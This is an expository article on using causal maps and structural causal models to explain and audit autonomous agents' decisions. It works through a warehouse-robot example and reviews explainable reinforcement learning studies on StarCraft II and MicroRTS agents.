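# Causal maps for auditing autonomous decisions in real time

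## What a causal map of a decision is

A causal map is a diagram in which nodes represent factors or events and arrows show which ones influence others. In a causal map of a decision, one node is the decision, and the arrows leading into it show which factors produced it. Researchers have drawn such maps for game-playing programs, self-driving cars, language models and teams of software agents.

Much of this work is meant for the operator, the person who supervises an autonomous system while it runs and can intervene. The operator sees what the system does but not why. A delivery robot that turns round halfway down an aisle may have met an obstacle or misread a shadow. Even a correct action may have been taken for the wrong reason. A robot that stops in front of a worker might have detected the worker, or it might have detected the yellow line behind which workers usually stand, in which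 case it will fail when somebody stands elsewhere. With a map of the reasons, the operator could check those as well as the result. How useful this check is depends on what the map's arrows mean and how errors in them can be found.

### From belief diagrams to structural models

An early use of causal maps to study decisions came from political science. *Structure of Decision* (Axelrod, 1976) presented "cognitive maps", graphs of what a decision-maker claimed to believe about a particular problem, and applied them in five empirical studies of five policy areas. The analysts worked from documents and answers to open-ended questions. They wanted to know whether policymakers acted in line with their beliefs and whether those beliefs could help forecast their next actions. An arrow in one of these maps records a person's claim that one thing influences another. The influence may not exist, and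 the person may have decided for some other reason.

A separate line of work gave the arrows a meaning that an experiment can contradict. It goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who combined equations with diagrams in 1921. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) illustrates his method with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, linked by the equation y = βx + u. Here β is the strength of the effect and u is everything else that could affect the symptom. Rearranging the equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom caused the disease. Wright's diagram rules out that reading because its only arrow between the two runs from disease to symptom.

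The computer scientist Judea Pearl built on this from the mid-1990s with the structural causal model, a causal map in which each node has an equation that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it. The model combines graph methods from probabilistic reasoning with equations that economists and social scientists were already using. It also incorporates the "potential outcomes" of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, who compared what would happen to the same individual with and without a treatment.

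Pearl regards the other approaches as special cases of his own. *Causal Inference* (2025) instead compares potential outcomes, structural models and causal graphs as three frameworks, and mentions a further, decision-theoretic approach that uses only what people can observe and avoids counterfactuals. Causal graphs have a practical advantage for explaining decisions to an operator. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that graphs convey the basic assumptions to people without technical training, who can then help question those assumptions.

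### A worked example: the robot that turns back

Take a warehouse robot with a simple rule. It turns back (T) if its battery is low (L) or the aisle is blocked (K). A lamp on its casing (D) lights exactly when the battery is low. Each letter is a variable that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Two equations describe the robot:

T = max(L, K)

D = L

The map that goes with them has three arrows:

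K → T ← L → D

The values of L and K come from outside the model, and the equations then determine the values of all the other variables. Suppose the warehouse logs 1,000 trips, with a low battery on 100 of them, a blocked aisle on 50, and both on 5.

| Battery low (L) | Aisle blocked (K) | Lamp lit (D) | Turns back (T) | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
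| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 855 |

The robot turned back on 145 trips. The lamp was lit on 100 trips, and the robot turned back on all of them, so P(T=1 | D=1) = 100/100 = 1, where the upright bar means "among the trips on which". An analyst with only the log might well draw an arrow from the lamp to the turn. To test whether the lamp causes the turn, somebody has to switch the lamp on by hand.

Doing so is an intervention: setting a factor to a value by force, to see what changes as a result. In a structural causal model, an intervention deletes the equation for that factor, puts a constant in its place and leaves every other equation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the factor. Pearl's notation for it is do(D=1). For the robot, D = L gives way to D = 1. The batteries and the aisles stay as they were, and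 the equation for T does not contain D, so

P(T=1 | do(D=1)) = P(L=1 or K=1) = (100 + 50 − 5)/1,000 = 0.145.

With the lamp forced on for every trip, the robot still turns back on the same 145 trips. Selecting trips with a lit lamp also selects trips with a low battery, but switching the lamp on by hand does not drain the battery. If the battery is forced low on every trip, the robot turns back on all 1,000, and if it is kept charged, the robot turns back only on the 50 with a blocked aisle. Changing the battery from charged to low therefore raises the turn-back rate from 0.05 to 1, while switching on the lamp has no effect on the rate.

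No amount of ordinary logging could have settled this, because the columns for L and D are identical. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation without experiment cannot test. He adds that these assumptions are expressed by the missing arrows. An arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be weak, whereas a missing arrow rules one out. One assumption in the robot's map is that low batteries and blocked aisles have no common cause. If busy shifts caused both, the map would need another node, or a two-headed arrow to mark the omitted cause. The rate at which the robot turns back on trips with a charged battery would then no longer match the rate that would result if the warehouse charged every battery.

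The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also defines an arrow precisely. X points to Y if, for some setting of the other nodes, forcing X to a different value changes Y. Changing L changes T only when the aisle is clear, but that is enough for an arrow from L to T. The arrows also depend on which nodes the mapmaker chooses, so two people can draw different but correct maps of the same robot. For example, if one of them adds a node for the "return to dock" flag that the robot's planner sets, the direct arrow from L to T becomes two arrows with the flag in the middle.

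A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. If the robot turned back on a trip with a low battery and a clear aisle, we can ask whether it would have done so with a charged battery. To find out, we keep the recorded background for that trip (K = 0), set L = 0, and solve the equation again. This gives T = max(0, 0) = 0, so the robot would have gone on. Charging every battery, by contrast, leaves a rate of 0.05, because that figure also averages over trips with blocked aisles. Repeating the calculation for the whole log shows that 95 of the 145 turns would not have happened with a charged battery and that the other 50 would have happened anyway.

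On the five trips where both conditions held, changing either one alone doesn't change the outcome. An actual cause is the event that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion, and identifying it on these trips requires a further definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on the simple definitions.

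Counterfactuals require more of a model than interventions do. Pearl points out that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so an experiment on a population may not show whether a particular patient's death depended on the treatment. Software is a little easier to test. An engineer who has saved a program's inputs, internal state and random numbers can rerun the same decision with one input changed, although it is harder to rerun what happened in the warehouse around it.

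The equation for T is the robot's policy, the rule by which an autonomous system chooses an action in each situation. Creager and colleagues treat a decision-maker's policy as one of the structural equations, which an analyst can replace whole. If T = K replaces T = max(L, K), the robot ignores its battery and turns back on 50 trips instead of 145. On the other 95 trips, it now carries on with a low battery. The model has no node for running out of power, so it can't be used to predict whether the robot would reach the end of the aisle. Creager and colleagues also give each variable a separate copy for each time step, because each decision changes the situation for the next one. For example, a robot that turns back and recharges changes L for its next trip. When each variable has one node per trip, that influence runs forward in time and the arrows don't form a cycle.

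A person wrote this robot's rule and can read it directly. Most policies of interest are learned, so nobody has written down the equation for T. It is distributed across the weights of a neural network, and the mapmaker has to choose the nodes before looking for any arrows.

### Three things a map can describe

Causal maps that look alike may describe quite different things, and evidence that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

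Some causal maps describe what a system tends to do under given conditions. The log of 1,000 trips supports a map of this type, and interventions on the robot's surroundings can correct it without anyone opening the robot. In *Causality and Decision-making*, Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025) deliberately restrict themselves to this level. They specify each component of a system only by its influence on other components and the interactions an outside observer can see, leaving out its internal state. Among other things, they use the method to trace faults among the small cooperating programs in large software systems, where an investigator may be unable to see inside each part.

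Other maps describe the computation inside the system. Suppose a second robot's program never reads the battery gauge, but turns the robot back when its camera shows that its own lamp is lit. Its ordinary log would be identical to the first robot's. Forcing the lamp on would reveal the difference from outside, but only if someone thought to test the lamp. A map of the program itself is more useful to an engineer who has to repair the robot or wants to know what else might register as a lit lamp. The nodes in this map are internal quantities, such as the value of the planner's flag or the activity of a group of artificial neurons, and an intervention overwrites one of them while the program runs.

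A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs. One can draw it as a graph with arrows from earlier entries to later ones. The robot's trace might show the battery reading at 10:02:04, the lamp at 10:02:05 and the turn at 10:02:06, even though the lamp did not cause the turn. Unless something else establishes the influence, an arrow in this graph means "came before" or "passed data to", and a reader who takes it to mean "because of" will repeat the analyst's mistake about the lamp.

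A system's own account of its reasons, such as the explanation a language model writes next to its answer, is closest to what Axelrod's group mapped because it is a statement about a decision. Someone has to check whether it accurately describes the computation.

### Faithfulness and surrogates

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate it from other qualities people want in an explanation. It is usually contrasted with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. "It turned back because its warning lamp came on" is plausible but, for the first robot, false. Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since hardly any explanation of a large model would pass an all-or-nothing test.

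The difficulty is greatest with surrogates, which are simpler models fitted to imitate a system's behaviour and need not share its inner workings. Suppose an analyst fits the rule "turn back if the lamp is lit or the aisle is blocked" to the robot's log, and the rule matches the robot's behaviour on all 1,000 trips. If the lamp is then forced on for every trip, the rule predicts 1,000 turns but the robot makes 145, so the rule is wrong on 855 trips. Its perfect fit to the log didn't prevent this error, because the lamp's state had always matched the battery's in the past.

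*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a language model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, without having to read the model's internal workings. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to an altered version of the question. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the predictions. The paper compares this approach to LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that fit a simple model to a complicated one around a single case. However, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) lists LIME among the tools that often produce plausible explanations without representing the model faithfully.

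Much of the disagreement is about which inputs count as related. The lamp rule passes the prediction test if the altered cases are just more ordinary trips, but fails badly if they include trips where the lamp was switched by hand. Even a good score shows only that the explanation matches behaviour, while Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter standard requires it to match the process that produced the behaviour.

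Other tests change the input. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes measures that delete the words an explanation picks out and record how far the model's confidence falls. The ERASER benchmark includes the reverse test, in which the model must decide from those words alone. The two tests can disagree, as they do on the five trips where the robot had two problems at once. The robot still turns back when the low-battery reading is deleted, which makes the battery look irrelevant, but it also turns back when given only that reading, which makes the battery look like the whole reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A map's score on one test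 is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on another.

The survey also describes a test in which researchers train a smaller surrogate model to reproduce the original's decisions, apply the same explanation method to both, and count agreement between the two explanations in the method's favour. This measure seems doubtful because two models can make the same decisions for different reasons, as the two robots do on ordinary trips. A faithful method should then give different explanations.

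Any test of an explanation must be one that the explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition and cites experiments in which researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers. If a method's output stays the same after that change, it cannot be an explanation of the model. In the warehouse, the equivalent test is to load a scrambled control program into the robot. If the display still reads "battery low, so turning back", it has been describing the battery and not the robot's reasons.

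### Global and local maps

A global map summarises a policy's strategy over many decisions, and a local map explains one decision or moment. The robot's three-arrow diagram is global. For a trip with a low battery and a clear aisle, the local map has only one arrow, from L to T.

A good global map can mislead a reader who needs a local one, and vice versa. The battery matters more than the aisle across the log, since it alone accounts for 95 of the 145 turns, but someone who expects a flat battery whenever the robot turns back will be wrong on 45 trips. Local surrogates, which are simple models fitted around a single trip, have the opposite weakness. A surrogate fitted around a trip with a blocked aisle would give the battery no weight, because changing the battery there doesn't change the action, while one fitted around a trip with a clear aisle would give it full weight. Both are accurate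 near the trips they were fitted to, but an operator who applies either one to the next trip may predict the wrong action. The global map is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to release a policy. An operator who must decide within seconds whether to override one action needs the local map, and may also need the global one to notice that the action is unusual.

### Audit and trust, live and afterwards

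An audit succeeds if the reader can find a wrong reason when there is one, whereas trust is the reader's willingness to rely on the system. A map can improve one and reduce the other. For example, the robot that watches its lamp through a camera might sometimes mistake the reflection of a forklift's light for its own. A display reading "battery low → turning back" would look sensible, and the operator would probably go on relying on the robot. A display reading "lamp seen → turning back" would expose the fault, and the operator's trust would drop, as it should. If a study measured only how much operators trusted the robot, the first display would score higher even though it hides the fault.

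*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns of the same problem in language models, whose persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a reliance on chance correlations or on evidence that does not support the answer. The two questions therefore need different experiments. To test a map as an audit tool, researchers can plant a known fault and count how many readers find it. To test trust, they can record how often people accept the system's decisions and whether they accept the right ones. A map might also improve a reader's mental model, meaning what they believe about how the system works and what it will do next, without changing how much they rely on the system.

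A live causal map has to appear while the operator can still act, which leaves little opportunity for experiments. A moving robot can't repeat the last ten seconds with a charged battery, so the map has to come from the system's internal values or from a model fitted and tested beforehand. An investigator working afterwards has more time, has the complete trace and knows the outcome. Given a simulator or a saved state, the investigator can also rerun the decision with one factor changed.

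Hindsight can also lead an investigator to draw a false arrow. Suppose warehouse cameras show that a pallet was blocking the aisle, and the investigator draws an arrow from the pallet to the robot's turn. If the robot's sensor missed the pallet and the robot turned back because its battery was low, the arrow is false, even though it fits the footage. The map needs a node for what the sensor reported, which the investigator can add only if the robot recorded it at the time.

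## A StarCraft II agent explained by a hand-specified causal graph

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, acts, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of them. A "model-free" agent does this without building an explicit model of its surroundings, so training produces a policy but no equations for an engineer to read. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) found no earlier work that used a causal model to explain such agents. They proposed the action influence model, which first appeared in a 2019 preprint, to do so. Later researchers have extended it or argued against it.

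Their agent plays StarCraft II, a real-time game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base, trains soldiers and tries to destroy the opponent's base. The full game has a vast number of possible states and actions. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the team reduced the game to four actions and nine state variables to generate explanations. The actions are to build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit and attack. Four of the variables count the agent's workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and military units (N). The others are the health and location of those military units, the enemy's location, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

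### Arrows that belong to actions

In an ordinary structural causal model, each variable inside the model has one equation. In an action influence model, every arrow carries the name of an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action, or set of actions, that can change it. The equation F(X.A) gives the effect on variable X of taking action A. For example, the number of military units depends on supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a unit:

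N = F(N.train)(S, B)

When the agent does something else, this equation does not apply. The reward variables are the nodes with no arrows leaving them, which in this graph are destroyed units and destroyed buildings. Building a supply depot therefore leads to reward along the chain

S → N → destroyed units, destroyed buildings

The arrows in this graph run from an action to its consequences, rather than from the reasons to the action as in the warehouse robot's map, so the graph shows what the action helps achieve. None of its nine nodes represents the agent's decision.

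People draw the graph, and the program uses regression to fit its equations. During training, the program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step, then fits the equations to random batches of these records. A step on which the agent built a supply depot updates only the equation for S under that action. Any regression method can be used, and for StarCraft II the team assumed linear relationships.

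Madumal and colleagues defend this division of labour by arguing that people can specify the direction of influence much more easily than a program can learn the whole environment, and that data can test what they specify. The regression can weaken an arrow, but it cannot add one that the person left out. Pearl pointed out that missing arrows carry the strongest assumptions, so the data does least to correct the weakest part of the method.

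### "Why not build barracks?"

To answer a "why" question, the program starts at the variable the action changes directly and follows the arrows to the rewards. The complete explanation lists every variable along the way with its current value. Because a long list could overwhelm the reader, the program keeps only the first and last links of the chain.

The explanation includes the last link because the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton found that people regard the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. A reward is only a number, so the explanation includes the variables that lead directly to it. These variables give a long-term motive but do not explain this particular step, so the program also keeps the action's immediate effect. Madumal and colleagues call this a simple definition and note that one could instead choose links based on what the reader already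 knows. The supply-depot chain has no links between the first and the last, so the explanation omits nothing. In a longer chain, the reader would not see a false arrow in the middle.

The program answers a "why not" question by comparing the agent's action with the alternative. In the paper's example, the agent has built a supply depot and somebody asks why it did not build barracks. The program first takes the chain for the supply depot, which starts at S, and the current values of its variables. It then takes the chain for barracks, which starts at B and also runs through N to the rewards, and works out the values under which the agent would have chosen barracks.

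| Variable | Actual state | State in which barracks would be the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Workers (W) | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots (S) | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks (B) | 2 | 2 |
| Military units (N) | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

The explanation includes only the variables that differ, so it keeps the number of supply depots (S=1 against S=3) and omits the number of military units, which is unchanged. A template turns this into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is "more desirable", in order "to have more Supply Depots", as "the goal is to have more Destroyed Units and Destroyed buildings". The sentence leaves out both depot counts, although "it has one depot and would want three first" would be more useful to somebody trying to predict the next move.

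The source of the 3 is also unclear. Under the formal definition, variables that precede the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations simulate the ones that follow it. Building barracks does not change the number of supply depots, so S would stay at 1. The paper describes 3 as the optimal value, meaning the one at which the agent would choose barracks. But that choice depends on the agent's policy, and the equations contain only the effects of actions on the game.

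### Tests on six agents

The team tested whether the fitted equations could predict trained agents' next actions in StarCraft II and five standard practice environments. The program puts the current state into every equation, measures how far each result is from the variable's actual value, and predicts the action associated with the largest gap. This assumes that a well-trained agent takes whichever action has the biggest effect, which the team acknowledges is an approximation.

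With linear regression, the method predicted 94.7% of the StarCraft II agent's actions. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, the best version reached 86.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Scores were lowest, around 57%, for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle accurately. Neural networks took longer to train than linear regression and improved accuracy little.

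The published results don't include the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action, so the StarCraft II figure is hard to judge. All of these predictions are also about ordinary play, and the false rule about the robot's lamp passed the same kind of test perfectly.

### What 120 people learned from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them into four equal groups. After learning to recognise the agent's actions, participants watched five 15-second clips of play. Participants in the groups with explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked, and received a sentence with a diagram in reply. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a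 wrong prediction earned 0.

| Group | What participants received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | Statements that an action is likely to increase some variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | The action influence graph with the agent's atomic actions added | 10.20 |
| Abstract causal | The action influence graph | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people learned very little from the video alone. When the team counted "I don't know" as wrong, the averages barely changed. With that scoring, people with the abstract graph predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, and people without explanations predicted about 4.2.

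The abstract graph had a statistically significant advantage over both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of explanation had no effect. The detailed graph had no significant advantage over either. Four of the eight clips showed behaviour that participants could work out only by combining chains from different training clips, and scores on these were slightly lower.

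Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. They rated the abstract graph significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. When they rated whether the explanation helped them understand, the difference was 0.4 points and not significant. The prediction test therefore showed a gain in understanding that participants' own ratings did not clearly show.

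Participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. None of these measures of trust differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues still list trust in their abstract among the measures on which causal explanations performed better, which their analysis does not support. With 30 people in each group, the result is compatible with either a modest rise in trust or none.

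The team had expected people who understood the agent's strategies better to trust it more. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent first, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent plays badly, people who understand it better ought to trust it less, so the lack of an increase in trust could be the right outcome. To test this, researchers would have to show people a strong agent and a weak one and check whether explanations raise trust in the strong one and lower it in the weak one. In this study, all participants saw the same agent, and none had to decide whether to accept or overrule its moves.

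It is also uncertain what the participants learned. A person who learns that barracks and depots allow more soldiers, and that soldiers destroy buildings, knows how StarCraft II works and can predict many moves of any sensible player. The chain for "build supply depot" depends only on the graph and the action, so an agent that picked its actions at random would get the same chain. By the standard of the scrambled control program, the chain explains the game rather than the agent, and it could not reveal that an agent built depots for a bad reason.

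### Adding the policy and the next step

The same four researchers acknowledged the problem in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), writing that their earlier equations model the environment and so explain "why an action would be a good idea", but not why the agent chose it. They added a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. They fitted the tree to the states the agent met in training and the actions it took there, so that it could serve as a surrogate for the policy. To keep the tree readable, they gave it no more end points than the agent has actions.

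An explanation now starts from the questions on the tree's path to the chosen action and keeps those whose variables also lie on that action's causal chain. For example, the path to "build supply depot" might depend on having 4 military units and 1 barracks. Barracks are not on the chain from supply depots to reward, so the explanation mentions only the 4 units and the goal.

The program also uses the tree to answer "why not" questions. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot when it has three barracks, and the tree's path to that action includes the condition "more than two barracks". The program lowers the count to 1.99, just under the threshold, and the tree's output changes to "build barracks". The explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99, which means that the agent already had enough barracks, since the game only has whole buildings.

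That threshold comes from the tree, and the agent's neural network may have a different one or none. An engineer could check by giving the network the altered state and seeing whether it chooses barracks.

The other addition came from a study in which thirty participants wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour, and the team sorted the ideas in them. The most frequent were the agent's actions and the features of its situation, followed by time, usually a future action that the present one would make possible. One participant wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could then train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

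To include such links, the researchers trained a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, to predict the later action that most depends on the current one. The explanation mentions this "distal" action if it lies on the causal chain. When the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it did not build barracks, the older method's explanation is that more units will help destroy the enemy. The newer explanation also includes the fact that the agent has fewer units than "the optimal number 18" and the prediction that training a marine will enable an attack.

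The decision tree predicted the agents' actions better than the old equations in all six environments, though by less than one percentage point in the Lunar Lander spacecraft simulation.

| Environment | State variables | Actions | Best result with the old equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
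| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 14 | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

A study with 90 people had less uniform results. Each participant saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II software, one with no explanations, one with the older causal explanations and one with distal explanations. In the battle scenario, people predicted correctly 60% of the time with distal explanations, about 50% with the older ones and 38% with none. In a rescue mission, the figures were 80%, 71% and 62%. In both scenarios, distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the older type.

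Distal explanations had a clear advantage only in a collaborative building task, with 81% correct against 50% for the older explanations and 46% for none. Unlike in the other tasks, participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent. A distal explanation includes an action that the agent's current move makes possible, so it may have nearly given participants the answer. The researchers leave explaining the large effect to future work.

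The older explanations did less well here than in the study of 120 people. They did better than no explanation at all only in the battle scenario, and even there one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The new study did not measure trust, so the first study's question about trust remains open. The researchers again drew every graph by hand and accepted that this may become infeasible in larger domains.

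### Learning the graph from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. Their program infers the arrows from the record of play. It draws an arrow from a variable or action at one step to a variable at the next if the first still helps to predict the second once all the other current variables and actions are known. They prove that this rule recovers the correct arrows under certain assumptions.

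One of these assumptions is that variables never appear unrelated by coincidence. The warehouse robot's log violates this assumption because the lamp and the battery always match in it. Once the program has one, the other adds no information, so the rule would draw no arrow from either to the turn.

The graph at this stage covers all actions at once. Learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into small portions, and it would be impossible where an action is a continuous quantity such as engine throttle. Yu and colleagues instead train a neural network that gives each arrow a weight depending on the action. For an arrow from variable i to variable j, the weight is

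α(i→j) = exp(kᵢ · qⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · qⱼ))

Here kᵢ is a list of numbers learned for variable i, qⱼ is a list computed from the action, and the sum runs over all state variables with an arrow into j. For a given action, the map keeps only the arrows whose weights exceed a chosen threshold, which turns the single graph into an action influence model. To explain a decision, the program simulates several steps ahead using the agent's policy and the fitted equations, then highlights the paths that lead to reward.

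They applied this to a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent must produce as many marines as possible within 15 minutes. In one example, the agent increases its supply depots from 7 to 11. Its barracks increase from 1 to 6 over the following steps, and after four steps it has 6 marines and a reward of 6. The short explanation includes only the marines and the reward. It omits the intermediate step of building barracks, which the plan depended on and where an operator might see it fail.

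The learned graph captured several rules of the game, including that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. It had no arrow from workers to money, although in StarCraft II more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not having explored building workers enough during training to reveal the connection. A missing arrow in a learned graph can therefore mean that there is no influence or that the agent never tried the relevant actions. An engineer who knows the game can spot the omission and learn something about the agent's training, but in an unfamiliar environment would mistake it for a lack of influence.

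To measure accuracy, the team built a small environment with known causes and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the causal dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when they learned a separate graph for each action. When they used the weights without first searching for arrows, the figure was 90.0%. In the marine exercise, skipping that search produced false claims, such as that the number of supply depots grows just because time passes.

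They also used the learned model to train agents, which performed almost as well as agents trained with denser models that people cannot read. They think using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This improves on fitting a map afterwards, because an error in the model affects what the agent learns as well as what the reader sees. However, the policy is still a separate neural network, and the graph does not show how that network weighs the consequences it was trained on. The experiments did not test whether the explanations helped a reader.

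People also still have to choose the variables. The game's interface offered hundreds, too many for the search, so the team reduced them by hand to six: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object to tying arrows to actions, because in games with many units such arrows mostly restate what each type of unit can do.

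## Mapping a game agent's strategy from its recorded play

MicroRTS is a small real-time strategy game with the same basic mechanics as StarCraft II, and researchers use it to train and compare game-playing programs. Each of the two players commands all of its units at once. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) adapted the game for reinforcement learning in *Gym-μRTS* and pointed out that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of units. With ten units that have five options each, a player chooses among 5¹⁰ joint actions, or nearly ten million.

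An action influence model ties every arrow to an action and would need separate equations for each one. Many of its arrows would also be the same in every game. In Zhang and colleagues' example, attacking units can affect an enemy base in only one way, so the arrow between them would appear whatever the player's strategy. When a dozen units act together while the enemy also moves, no single command accounts for the loss of an enemy unit.

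CausalXRL, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore leaves actions out of its strategic maps. The nodes are counts, such as the number of barracks, and the program infers the arrows between them from recorded games. According to the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues, the mapped agent is a "gridnet" agent, a neural network that issues a command for every cell of the board in one step. It plays blue on a 16 × 16 board against CoacAI, which won the 2020 MicroRTS competition and plays red.

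### From unit counts to arrows

The agent receives the board as 27 features for each of its 256 cells. Experts replace these with a short list of concepts, each of them the number of units of one type on one side. An appendix sets out a procedure for choosing concepts in a new environment. Experts watch replays and propose concepts independently, argue over the disputed ones with the same replay in front of them, and then vote. The score of a concept is

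S = Σ cᵢvᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if expert i accepts it and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is that expert's confidence. If two experts accept a concept with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a third rejects it with 0.5, S is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Concepts that score above a preset threshold become nodes.

The program then records many games and stores the counts each time any of them changes. For every ordered pair of counts, it estimates how the first affects the change in the second by the next stored state. It does this with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART), a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and produces a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate. Suppose the pair is blue ranged units and red heavy units. The fitted function f predicts the change in red heavy units, Y, from the number of blue ranged units, z, and the other counts, x. The effect is

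E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes with z at 1 and at 0. Before fitting, the program rescales each count so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The formula therefore compares a state with an average number of ranged units to a state with one standard deviation more, with the other counts equal.

For the global map, the program collects estimates of this effect and draws an arrow only if nearly all of them have the same sign, meaning that the 2.5th percentile is above zero or the 97.5th is below it. Zhang and colleagues describe this rule as conservative, and it can miss an important cause. In the warehouse, a low battery changes the robot's action on the 950 trips with a clear aisle but not on the 50 with a blocked one. The lowest 5% of the effects are therefore zero, which puts the 2.5th percentile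 at zero, and the program draws no arrow from the battery to the turn, even with perfect estimates. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar states and drawing an arrow if any group shows a consistent effect.

A local map uses the same fitted trees with the counts from a single moment, and labels each arrow with its average effect. The formula still sets the count at the start of the arrow to the standard values of 0 and 1, whatever its actual value. The label on the arrow from ranged units is therefore the same whether blue has one ranged unit or six, although adding a seventh unit may help less than adding a second. An analyst can choose other values to compare, but would have to know to do so.

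### Ranged units against heavy units

In the paper's main example, one of blue's workers is building a barracks while red, which already has one, is producing a heavy unit. A heavy unit can take 4 points of damage and deals 4 to a neighbouring unit with each hit. A ranged unit can take only 1 point and deals 1, but from up to three cells away. The local map includes these arrows:

| From | To | Effect |
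|---|---|---|
| Blue barracks | Blue ranged units | Increase |
| Blue ranged units | Red heavy units | Decrease |
| Blue heavy units | Red heavy units | Decrease |
| Blue ranged units | Blue heavy units | Decrease |
| Blue heavy units | Blue ranged units | Decrease |

Zhang and colleagues give the effect of blue ranged units as −0.88 and that of blue heavy units as −0.55. They conclude that the chain from barracks to ranged units to fewer red heavy units is the promising strategy. The agent then follows it, and a ranged unit from the new barracks destroys a red heavy unit. Their conclusion makes sense only if the two numbers are effects on red heavy units, but the numbers follow a sentence about the trade-off between blue's ranged and heavy units, so they could also belong to the last two arrows in the table.

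Even on that reading, the labels are effects per standard deviation, whereas a player buys individual units. Ranged and heavy units both cost 2 resources. If one standard deviation were two ranged units but only one heavy unit, the effects per unit would be about −0.44 and −0.55, and heavy units would be the better purchase. An operator also needs the standard deviations to compare the two labels.

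Barracks can produce light, heavy and ranged units, so a strong arrow from barracks to ranged units partly reflects what this agent tends to choose. This improves on the StarCraft II graph, which would show the same chain for an agent that acted at random. The arrow from ranged units to red heavy units is harder to interpret because it reflects the rules of combat and the habits of both players.

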